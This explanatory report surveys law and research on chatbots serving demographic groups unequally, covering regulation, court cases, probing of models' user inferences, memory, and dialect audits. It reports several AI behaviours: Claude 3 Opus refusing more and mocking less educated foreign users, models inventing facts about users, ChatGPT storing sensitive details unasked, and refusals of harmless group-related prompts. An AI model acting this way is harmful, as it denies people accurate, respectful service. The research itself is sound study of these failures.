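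Colorado's separate Chatbot Safety Act starts on the same day. It targets general-purpose public chatbots, according to the law firm Seyfarth, but its duties cover matters such as users' ages, self-harm and telling users they are talking to an AI, not equal service. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's new privacy rules on automated decisions, also in force from January, apply only where software substantially replaces human judgement in decisions such as lending or hiring. Texas, by contrast, has a discrimination law that can apply to an ordinary chatbot. Since January 2026 it has banned AI systems developed or deployed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but under that law a disparate impact alone does not prove intent.

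The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reports. High-risk systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry body Leaseurope. The amendment also widened the legal basis for using sensitive data in some bias checks, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

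A typical customer-service chatbot is not high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act's main requirement for such a chatbot, which took effect on 2 August 2026, is that users must be able to tell they are dealing with an AI, as CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* describes. The Act places this duty on the system's "provider", a word it uses more broadly than the AI industry does. A shop that commissions a chatbot and offers it under its own name can be the provider, even if another company trained the model. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination by itself.

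A shop in the EU must disclose that its chatbot is an AI, and it must obey the same discrimination law as a shop with human staff. Neither the AI Act nor Colorado's law requires a shop to test whether its chatbot serves all groups equally well. British public bodies have a stronger duty. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because the force had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the supplier's secrecy about its training data as an excuse. Courts would probably hold a British council that buys a chatbot to the same standard.

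### Dividing responsibility between companies

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known case about a deployer's responsibility for what its chatbot tells a customer. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The chatbot linked to a page on the airline's website that gave the opposite rule. As the British Columbia tribunal understood it, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

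The ruling does not bind other courts, did not involve discrimination and left open whether the airline could recover the money from the software's supplier. But it suggests that a customer who loses money through a wrong answer might sue over that answer alone, without proving that the chatbot makes more errors for her group. Such a claim would not help a woman who received a defensible salary recommendation that was lower than a man's.

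In *Open Communities v. Harbor Group*, filed in September 2023, the fair housing organisation Open Communities, based in Illinois, and Elizabeth Richardson, a Black renter, sued both Harbor Group, which manages flats across the US, and PERQ, which supplied its leasing chatbot. They alleged that the "preprogrammed" chatbot detected people who would pay with a Housing Choice Voucher, a federal rent subsidy, and told them of a blanket ban on vouchers. If so, every voucher holder got the same answer, and the racial effect came from the racial makeup of voucher holders. In Illinois, 78% of recipients were Black, according to an Open Communities press release cited by The Daily Northwestern (2023).

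The case ended in a settlement in which Harbor Group agreed not to reject applicants solely because of their source of income and accepted two years of monitoring by Open Communities. PERQ promised not to give any client a chatbot that breaks the Fair Housing Act by automatically denying housing to voucher holders, Evanston Now reports. The defendants admitted no wrongdoing, and the case produced no ruling on when a chatbot's supplier is liable. The case was also fairly easy to bring because the chatbot stated the policy outright, whereas a language model that is slightly less helpful to some renters leaves no such statement to use as evidence.

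Courts have said more about suppliers in *Mobley v. Workday*, a dispute over software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none. In July 2024 a federal court in California ruled that he could sue Workday as an agent of the employers that used its software, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The court dismissed his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. The law firm Epstein Becker Green quotes the court's warning against "an artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers".

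In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants, a preliminary step (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Workday argued that the age discrimination statute gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, a view that two federal appeals courts share, according to HR Dive. In June 2026 the judge again declined to dismiss the central claims, according to CXM's *What the Workday Ruling Means for AI Hiring Discrimination* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

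The agent theory would suit a company like PERQ if its chatbot turns renters away on a landlord's behalf. It fits less well for a provider that sells access to a general-purpose model, since the provider may not know that a landlord is using it. Colorado's new law also limits developers' liability for the decisions it covers. In a state discrimination case, each company is liable for its own share of the fault, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended, documented or marketed it. A model provider that bans the use of its model for such decisions would probably not be liable, leaving the deployer to pay. The law also voids contract terms that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to the other party.

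Many chatbots involve a third company, which builds the product on someone else's model and sells it to the deployer. Byte Back (2026) reports that draft Colorado rules from August 2026 would require such a company to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on. A deployer such as a landlord would then at least learn what the developer knows about the system's limits, but only if the law covers that system.

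Texas recently took another route, suing OpenAI under consumer protection law. The suit alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. OpenAI both trains the model and runs the chatbot, so the suit does not address how liability would be split if separate companies did each. Consumer protection law could also apply to unequal service if a company advertised its chatbot as working equally well for everyone when its own tests had found otherwise.

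## How a chatbot learns or guesses who the user is

Many discrimination claims depend on whether a chatbot reacted to a customer's race, sex or nationality. Even if the customer never mentioned any of these, the deployer's software may have supplied a name from the account, and the customer's wording and interests may have given further hints.

A model can identify who a user is without changing its reply. For example, it can guess correctly that a user is French and still give a temperature in Fahrenheit. It can also answer men and women differently without identifying anyone's gender, if the women discussed different topics from the men earlier in their conversations.

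### Which cues reach the model

The clearest cue is a user's own statement, such as "I'm a Muslim woman looking for a gym". Every deployer passes such statements to the model, because the model has to read a message to answer it. If users put the same information in a profile form, like the one ChatGPT offers, the model also receives it in later conversations.

A chatbot usually gets a user's name from their account. A bank or airline whose chatbot greets customers by name often includes the name in the system prompt. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) tested system prompts with lines such as "The user's name is" followed by a first name, as well as messages in which users introduced themselves. The researchers took the names from North Carolina voter registrations and kept only those with a link of at least 90% to one combination of gender and ethnicity. Many real customers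 have names with much weaker links. A deployer that only wants a greeting could have its software add the name to the finished reply, so that the model never receives it.

A user's dialect and grammar are part of the message, so any deployer of a text chatbot passes them to the language model, even if unintentionally. The deployer could withhold them only by rewriting what customers wrote, which might change the meaning.

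What users ask about and buy can also hint at who they are. Asking about a Kwanzaa celebration hints at a user's race, and asking for halal recipes hints at their religion. A shop that sends the model a customer's purchase history to improve its recommendations sends many such hints at once, probably without thinking of them as data about race or religion.

Deployers send location and language on purpose, since a chatbot cannot quote a delivery date without an address. In a segregated city, the address is also a clue to the user's race. Users also reveal their location through small details. For *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations in which a user mentions a local shop, such as the French retailer Fnac, or gives a phone number in a national format. The best models identified the right country out of ten about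 80% of the time from one such detail, and almost always from two.

If a deployer turns on memory, any of these cues can carry over into a later, unrelated conversation. For example, when a customer is shopping for a laptop, the model may receive a remark she made about church months earlier.

Whether a voice chatbot's language model receives the user's accent depends on the design. Some deployers convert speech to text and give the model only the transcript, which removes the accent but may leave transcription errors. Others use a model that processes sound directly and therefore receives every caller's accent and pitch. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) cites work by Wu and others in which audio models assigned lower probability to utterances that went against age and gender stereotypes. That suggests such models may associate speakers with stereotypes,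 but it does not show whether they infer race or nationality from an accent.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes a conversation, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. If the model represents its user internally, that representation is a pattern in the activations.

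A linear probe is a simple classifier for finding such a pattern. Researchers collect activations from conversations where they know the user's group, and fit one set of weights per group. To score a group, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant. The score for group *g* is therefore *w*₍g₎ · *h* + *b*₍g₎, where *h* is the list of activations, *w*₍g₎ the list of weights and *b*₍g₎ the constant. The probe predicts the group with the highest score.

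Neplenbroek and colleagues used probes to test whether stereotyped tastes alone would lead a model to assign a user to a group. They simulated 14,000 conversations with three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and the open-source OLMo 2 7B. The user first said hello, and in some conversations also stated an age, gender, race or social class. The user then made six rounds of requests about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The items were either neutral, like bread, or stereotyped, like miso soup for Asian users and beer for men. At several points the researchers added the unfinished sentence "I think the race of this user is" (or the equivalent for another trait) and applied a probe they had trained only on the greetings.

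When the user had not stated a race and mentioned only neutral items, the probe classified Gemma's user as Asian in 7.4% of conversations. When the user mentioned stereotypically Asian items instead, the figure was 98.8%. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Stereotypes about other groups, including women, men, teenagers and Hispanic people, also had significant effects on both models.

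Users would rarely have discovered the models' guesses about them by asking. When the simulated user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But when a user with stereotypically Asian tastes asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Stating an identity helped, but it did not always override stereotypes. In some conversations, the user claimed to belong to one group and then mentioned tastes associated with another. Gemma did worst with white users, non-binary users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. In these cases, the probe picked the stereotyped group 56.4% to 74.2% of the time and the stated group only 23.9% to 39.3% of the time. Llama retained stated identities better, but the probe read the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

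The researchers then tried to correct the models by steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs. They added a multiple of the probe's weights for the stated group, replacing *h* with *h* + *N* · *w*₍g₎. The models then ranked the stated group as most likely in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. If *N* was too large, the reply was reduced to the name of the group.

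Steering failed with users who had said nothing about themselves, which is the case where a typical shop would need it. When the researchers pushed the activations towards "no information", the answers to questions like the festival one mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. A deployer that rents a model usually cannot see or change its activations, so steering is mostly an option for the provider.

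### Does a probe find a belief about the user?

A probe can score well even if the model does not represent the user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined a 2024 study by Chen and others, whose best probes predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a Llama model with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg trained a classifier only on short sequences of words and letters, without a language model, and it scored 92% to 98% on the same kind of conversations. Language models had written those conversations to reflect each trait, so the text itself revealed the traits. Garg concludes that the probes' high accuracy cannot establish that the model represents its user, but does not claim that no such representation exists.

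This objection applies less to the probes that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained. The training greetings mention no soup or hobbies, so a word counter trained on them would have had few clues to use. However, the researchers added a sentence asking the model to guess about the user, so the probe may show what the model would guess when asked, which is not necessarily something it infers while recommending a restaurant.

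Probes trained on stated identities may also fail when users do not state theirs. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer multiple-choice questions about the users behind some 58,000 texts. About 27,000 of the texts were real conversations, and the rest were adversarial prompts, which try to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers then tested whether probes could recover the models' answers from their activations. Probes trained on explicit statements of identity had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar statements but only about 0.4 on these texts. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. Probes trained on the texts themselves scored about 0.7 on them.

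When Holmov and colleagues averaged the representations of all users, the result decoded as a European man with a middle income, though with low confidence. They think the mix of conversations shaped this default. They also developed a stronger form of steering, which changed Llama's answer about the targeted trait in 78% of tests but also changed 37% of its answers about other traits. A provider that used it to correct a guess about gender might also change guesses about income or education.

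### Real users are harder to identify

Real people rarely mention six stereotyped interests in a row. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a far more capable model than those in the probe studies, to guess seven traits of the users in 7,481 real conversations. They checked the guesses against what the users had reported about themselves. Kimi did better than always guessing the largest group on only two traits, gender (58.6% against 49.8%) and English proficiency (70.4% against 58.9%). On ethnicity it did worse, at 68.4% against 73.2%. It guessed "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often.

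Each guess was based on a single conversation, so a chatbot with months of memory might guess more accurately. Still, the result suggests that studies with synthetic users overstate how well models identify real users' demographic groups. Analysts who try to infer customers' groups from chat logs have similar difficulty.

A chatbot may guess wrongly even when the cues are strong. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels. According to Neplenbroek and colleagues, it found that Llama 3.1 8B mostly guessed "White" unless the user's race was stated outright. So if Llama's replies change with a user's dialect, the model may be reacting to the wording without having inferred that the user is Black.

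### From a guess to a different reply

Models often fail to use a correct guess about the user when they answer. Miao and colleagues showed models a picture and asked for a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price, to test whether they would answer in the units the user would expect. Models that could name the user's country almost perfectly still often chose the wrong units. When told to work out the user's background before answering, the best models chose the right units about as often as they identified the country.

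A deployer that tells its chatbot to "tailor answers to the user's background" may cause the model to act on guesses it would otherwise have left unused. Acting on a guess is useful for choosing temperature units, but risky when the guess is about the user's race.

Chatbots can also reply differently to different groups without guessing who the user is, because groups tend to talk about different things. In the study of real conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salary, benefits and other matters to the end of each conversation. The conversation's topic generally predicted the answers better than the user's demographic traits did. For example, models recommended lower salaries after a conversation about job hunting. Younger people discussed job hunting more, which helps explain why they got slightly lower recommendations, even if the model hadn't inferred their age.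 But when the researchers controlled for topic, the influence of demographic traits typically fell by only about 14%, so topic seems to account for only part of the group differences.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) comes closest to connecting a cue, the model's internal activity and the reply. The researchers had GPT-4o write matched pairs of five-turn dialogues. One dialogue in each pair hinted at the user's race, gender or age group, and the other had neutral filler in the same places. Both ended with the same request for five films. The researchers ran 50 pairs for each of nine groups on five models of up to 14 billion parameters.

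For each pair, they subtracted the activations in the neutral version from those in the version with hints, and measured the size of the difference:

‖*h*(hints) − *h*(neutral)‖ / ‖*h*(request alone)‖

They did this only at the layers that carried the effect of the hints. When this number was larger, the two film lists tended to differ more, with a correlation as high as 0.87. Hints that the user was Black or a child significantly changed the films in all five models. Hints that the user was white did not significantly change the films in any model, and the correlation for those hints was weak.

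The team then removed the direction in the activations that the hints had in common. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, this reduced the share of recommended films associated with a race by up to 12.8 percentage points. An instruction to ignore demographics usually had a smaller effect, and on one model it sometimes moved the recommendations the wrong way. Removal was not always precise. In one Qwen test that combined race and age, films associated with race and films associated with age both became rarer.

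This is good evidence that the activity helps cause the change in recommendations, but it does not show that the model first infers that the user is Black. Because Kwanzaa is a topic as well as a cue to the user's race, a model that only suggested related films would produce the same pattern. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these two explanations.

Different cues for the same group may also affect replies differently. Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal and salary advice through three models, including GPT-5.2. For each question, they measured how much each cue shifted the answer from the one the model gave without a cue, then correlated these shifts across questions. The correlation was about 0.98 between Black and white versions of the same kind of cue, but only about 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same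 race, with African American English the least like the others. The gap may be partly because Black and white names are added to the prompt in otherwise identical lines, and the line itself affects the answer. Whatever the reason, a deployer cannot rule out an effect of dialect by testing only names.

### Profiles the model makes up

Some of what a chatbot says about a user has no basis. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave twelve models three facts about each of 150 fictional people, typically a job and a hobby or two. The models then did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift for the person or describing their apartment. A language model used as a grader sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about these people. It agreed with a human checker 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence.

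Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims were unsupported by the evidence. On average, 31.1% of claims were invented and 10.5% were stereotypes. Claims about people who fitted a stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, were unsupported more often (44.8%) than claims about people who defied one (37.0%).

These rates would probably be lower in customer service, because some of the tasks all but required the models to make up details. When the models had to describe an apartment from three facts about its owner, 57.8% of their claims were unsupported, compared with 27.0% in the gift task. When the researchers simply asked the models to list what they could infer, the grading model faulted only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences.

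An invented detail does more damage if the chatbot stores it. In a small trial with two fictional users, Sun and colleagues had the models update a memory profile over eight rounds. GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred traits per user. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" in the profile of a user who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The researchers had instructed the models to keep earlier entries, so the size of the profiles means little, but no model withdrew an inference in response to a contradiction from the user.

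### What memory stores

Real memories appear to be more accurate. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 ChatGPT memories from the chat histories of 80 people, who had obtained their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it. GPT-4o, used as the grader, judged that 77% of the memories restated or paraphrased what the user had written and 14% followed logically from it. It found weak or no support for the other 9%. For instance, after a user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored the memory "User likes Nirvana".

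Users had rarely asked ChatGPT to store these memories. The researchers searched the messages for words such as "remember" and "save", and found a request behind only 84 of the memories, or 4%. The search would have missed requests in unusual wording, but probably too few to change this conclusion.

About 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it, and names appeared in 41% of those. About 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, such as religion, ethnic origin and, most commonly, health. More than half of the participants had at least one such memory.

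OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive details such as race, religion or health unless the user explicitly asks. About 140 of the 2,050 memories (7%) contained sensitive details, but only 84 requests were detected. Even if all 84 had concerned sensitive details, ChatGPT would have stored about 60 sensitive memories without a detected request. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o did the sorting and agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on the legal categories.

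Users would also struggle to predict what ChatGPT will save. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to give new accounts a set of political views. They repeated the same statements up to ten times, and ChatGPT saved nothing. After eight messages of discussion about abortion, it saved a long summary of the user's opinions. When they opened a new chat and wrote only "I support DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion), ChatGPT saved that at once. On another account, ChatGPT saved nothing after eleven messages in favour of gun rights.

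## Wrong answers, failed tasks and refusals

The jacket question that Amazon's shopping assistant answered with links to other jackets was one of the prompts in the audit by Harvey and colleagues. They started with 30 questions that Amazon had published as suggestions or as examples of what customers were asking. They used the dialect-rewriting tool to put each question into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English, and kept the standard American original as a sixth version. They tested each version unaltered, then in lower case, then also without punctuation, and finally with typing errors added as well. This gave 30 × 6 × 4 = 720 prompts, which they entered into the Amazon app by hand.

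Researchers marked a reply from the assistant Rufus as unsure if it asked for clarification or said it lacked some information. They marked a reply as incorrect if it got a fact wrong or, for a question about a product, did not point to the relevant text on the page. Rufus gave significantly more incorrect replies in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than in standard American English. Failures were most common when a prompt combined one of the less prestigious dialects with typing errors. In one case, a typing error changed "OLED TVs" to "Olde TVs", and Rufus described the televisions' vintage look.

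### Questions without "is"

Speakers of African American and Singaporean English can leave out forms of the verb "to be", as in "This jacket machine washable?" Rufus got 25 of 36 product questions (69%) wrong when the verb was missing, compared with 6 of 108 (6%) when it was included. In all 25 cases, it searched for other products. This may be because a question without a verb looks like the phrases people type into a shop's search box.

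The 144 prompts in this comparison are six product questions in 24 versions each, so the exact percentages could be quite different for other products. But the gap is too large to be due to chance. Harvey and colleagues think training Rufus to handle such common grammatical patterns could greatly improve its service. That would not solve the whole problem, because Rufus also made more errors with Indian English, which seldom drops "is".

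The audit's results are less informative for the other dialects. The rewriting tool often left questions unchanged when converting them to Chicano English, so the lack of a significant gap for that dialect is weak evidence that its speakers get equal service. The tool also changes grammar much more than vocabulary. The researchers warn that prompts written by a tool can reveal bias against text in African American English but not, by themselves, bias against Black Americans.

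Entering hundreds of prompts by hand is slow, so the researchers also tried auditing a copy of the chatbot. A copy is made by giving the chatbot's system prompt to the language model it runs on, and it can be sent questions automatically. Rufus was hard to copy because its model and system prompt were both secret. The researchers instead used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with a system prompt that someone had posted online as Rufus's, which they could not verify. They sent this copy 1,620 prompts. Like Rufus, it gave unsure answers more often to prompts in the less prestigious dialects. On identical prompts, the two matched more than 90% of the time in whether they gave an unsure answer.

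That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two unrelated chatbots that are each unsure about 5% of prompts would agree on 90.5% of prompts by chance (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). The copy had no access to Amazon's products, so nobody could check whether its answers were correct, and it could not have reproduced the searches for other jackets. A copy is more useful when the auditor knows the real model and system prompt, but even then the researchers advise checking it against a small manual audit of the real chatbot.

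### Real people with shopping tasks

The retail study by Seshadri and colleagues avoids the problem of machine-made dialect, because real people wrote the messages. However, instead of doing their own shopping, each participant had to get a chatbot to carry out four assigned tasks from a set of 18, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model far behind those companies can rent today. The researchers chose it partly because newer models might have seen the tasks in training.

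The US participants were white people who mostly spoke Standard American English and Black people who mostly spoke African American English. Their overall success rates were 50.6% and 39.4%, respectively, and the gap was wider among older participants.

| Age | White, Standard American English | Black, African American English | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
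| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |

The overall gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. In their statistical model, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for the white group. Among people aged 55 and over they were about 3.5 times as high, but the exact size of that gap is unreliable because the estimate depends on 22 Black participants with four tasks each. The other groups had about 40 people.

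Black and white participants were equally polite, and both groups' conversations averaged about 15 turns, with about 12 words per customer message. The clearest difference was in how often the chatbot took the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as which item to send. This happened in 39.0% of Black participants' conversations and 25.2% of white participants' conversations.

The reason for the gap is harder to determine. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with human participants from across the study and attributed 62% of the failures to the user alone and about 24% to the chatbot alone. Some participants misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. This kind of failure may be rarer in a real shop, where customers know what they want. The researchers did not break these causes down by group, so part of the gap may reflect how participants handled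 the tasks they were assigned.

The study also cannot separate race from dialect, since the two always went together in the American groups. But the researchers had replaced the names in the tasks with labels such as "User b63", so a participant's race could affect the chatbot's responses only through what that person wrote.

A current model would probably complete more of these tasks for everyone. That could shrink the gap in percentage points without making the remaining failures any more evenly distributed. If success rose to 95% for one group and 90% for the other, the second group's tasks would still fail twice as often. The study used only one model for the chatbot, so its results don't show whether newer models have closed the gap.

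Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, the chatbot succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and none of these differences was statistically significant. This is not strong evidence of equal service, because with about 40 people per group and four tasks each, a difference between two countries would have to be around ten percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. The study also left out the customers most likely to struggle, since all the participants described themselves as at least proficient in English.

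### How well simulated customers predicted the results

Companies often test a chatbot like this with simulated users, which are language models that play the customer. Seshadri and colleagues ran a larger set of tasks five times with GPT-4o as the customer. They then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. This was almost the same as the rate for real white participants, but more than ten percentage points higher than the rate for Black participants.

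An average can also be right by accident. On the tasks where simulated customers never succeeded, real Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time. On those where simulated customers succeeded 60% of the time, real Americans managed only 39.0%. To capture such errors, the researchers sorted the tasks into the six levels and calculated

error = Σ *w*₍i₎ · |*s*₍i₎(real) − *s*₍i₎(simulated)|

where *s*₍i₎ is the success rate at level *i* and *w*₍i₎ is the share of the real conversations at that level. Taking the absolute value stops an overestimate on one level from cancelling an underestimate on another. The error was 11.7 percentage points for white participants and 20.3 for Black participants. Among people under 35, it was 13.0 for white Americans, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and Black Americans.

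Even a perfectly realistic simulated customer would show some error on this measure, because five runs give only a rough estimate of how hard a task is. A task with a 20% chance of success will fail all five runs about a third of the time. But the researchers used the same tasks and the same simulated results for every group, so this error does not readily explain why the predictions were so much worse for some groups.

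The simulated customers used expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for real customers, and asked questions about twice as often. When the researchers told the simulated customers to be less polite, the error fell by 4.9 points for Black Americans but rose by 2.4 points for white Americans. Giving them Indian names and a home in Mumbai improved the predictions for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving them Kenyan names and a home in Nairobi made the predictions for Kenyans 8.6 points worse.

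The chatbot's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same chatbot succeeded 67.0% of the time with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This difference of nearly nine points is almost as large as the gap between Black and white participants. A company that tested only with simulated customers could easily launch its chatbot without learning that it failed Black customers more often.

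### Older studies of dialect

Most of the detailed evidence on how chatbots reply to dialect, rather than whether they complete a task, comes from models that companies now have little reason to use. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with letters, text messages and social media posts in ten varieties of English. Native speakers of each variety rated the replies. They rated replies to the other eight varieties worse than replies to standard American and British English: 19% worse for stereotyping, 25% for demeaning content, 15% for condescension and 9% for comprehension.

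The researchers also told the models to imitate the writer's style. GPT-3.5 then understood the messages less well and stereotyped their writers more. GPT-4 was warmer and understood the messages better, but its replies contained 18% more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's. This is evidence against having a chatbot copy a customer's dialect without being asked, at least with models of that generation.

Using real messages has a weakness, because people in different places wrote about different things. A private letter from Kenya and a Reddit post about an American city differ in more than dialect, which may explain some of the difference in the ratings. Other researchers have tried to solve this by pairing tweets in African American English with translations into Standard American English. Harvey and colleagues found that in over 10% of the pairs in one widely used collection, the original contained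 more swear words than the translation. If a model responds badly to one of these originals, the swearing may be the reason.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses a larger collection of 17,479 tweets, with translations by a Google model. Three native speakers checked whether 2,000 of the translations kept the original meaning, and all three agreed with one another in 91.3% of cases. The researchers then tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. To continue the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". The preference for standard English was strongest after constructions such as "ain't nobody".

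This problem is different from a wrong answer and matters most when a chatbot drafts or edits text for users, since it may replace their way of writing with one they did not choose. The same study found that models gave the two dialect versions different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. A company that uses a model to sort complaints by how unhappy the customer sounds could therefore put some of them in the wrong queue. The six models date from 2024 and 2025. A preference for one continuation does not show that a model would misunderstand a question.

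### Education, fluency and country of origin

The best-known evidence that chatbots give some people less accurate facts comes from *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024). The researchers put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, varying the user's education, level of English and country. They compared the models' answers with their answers to the same questions without a biography.

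Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus showed the largest effects. It answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly when given no user biography, 94.8% for a well-educated Iranian, 91.7% for an American with little education, and 69.3% for an Iranian with little education. The two traits together lowered accuracy far more than either did alone. In the same experiment, GPT-4 scored between 95.4% and 96.2% for all four users.

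A biography of any kind seems to have distracted Meta's small Llama 3 8B model, so a lower score with a biography is not by itself evidence of discrimination. The model's science score fell from 88.7% without a biography to 66.0% for the less educated Iranian, but it also fell to 67.4% for the well-educated American, who did worse than the less educated American.

Claude also declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a user biography, while GPT-4 almost never refused. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals, they found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users and under 1% of those to highly educated users. Claude told one user that a question about ovulation was unrelated to his interests, which included fishing and old cars, but answered the same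 question correctly for others.

The biographies were close to caricature. In one, a user from a "small village in Russia" wrote that book learning was not his strength. The researchers accept that this may have exaggerated their results. Few customers describe themselves this way to a shop's chatbot, although a model with memory could accumulate similar information over time.

In the closest recent test, *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) varied the fluency of the user's English. They took real chatbot requests from Chinese speakers, mostly for help with writing, and had a language model translate each one into English at several levels of fluency. They then gave the same 5,000 translations to 34 open-weight models. A grading model scored the replies from 1 to 5. It also saw a good translation of each request so that it could judge whether the reply met the user's actual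 need.

Less fluent requests received worse replies. The researchers rated fluency on five qualities, each on a four-point scale, and replies scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for each additional point on a quality. For comparison, making the model ten times larger added about 0.21 points. A user at the bottom of the scale on several of these qualities might therefore get replies about as good as those a fluent user would get from a much smaller model.

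However, the content of the request, meaning how relevant and well developed its ideas were, had one of the strongest effects. A vague request gives a model less information, whoever wrote it. Better grammar did not reliably help, and when the researchers compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse replies. So the result does not suggest that grammatical mistakes in themselves lead to worse replies. The grading model's scores also agreed only moderately with human raters' scores, with a correlation of 0.55.

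The models did not copy users' spelling and grammar mistakes, but less well organised requests with plainer vocabulary tended to get replies with the same traits. This is unfortunate for people who want a chatbot's help because their English is weak. Zhou and colleagues tested only first replies, and a user may get a better one by trying again, though that takes time a fluent user does not have to spend. They also tested none of the closed commercial models that many deployers rent, so their study does not directly update the 2024 findings about Claude and GPT-4.

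### Refusing a group, or refusing to talk about one

Refusing a plain question is usually a failure for a shop's chatbot, but it may be good service from a tutoring chatbot that has instructions not to give away answers. It also matters whether the model is reacting to the person asking or to the people mentioned in the request. If a chatbot refuses to answer Ahmed's question about a parcel because he is Muslim, he has received worse service, but a chatbot that refuses to write an insulting joke about Muslims may be protecting them.

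*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) studied how often models refuse harmful requests that target different groups. All the models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was Taoists. By nationality, requests targeting Americans, Canadians and the French consistently had among the lowest refusal rates, so the models protected these groups less. These results don't directly measure how the same models treat Muslim or French users.

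The two issues can overlap, because people often ask about their own group. A filter that reacts to the word "Muslim" could block a harmless question about prayer times, and most people asking it would probably be Muslim. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) cites other work in which a small Llama model refused harmless prompts at different rates depending on the group they mentioned. It also points out that an evaluation will miss this pattern if it discards refusals before scoring answers. The disparity varies by model, and some models may have none.

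### When the user states an identity

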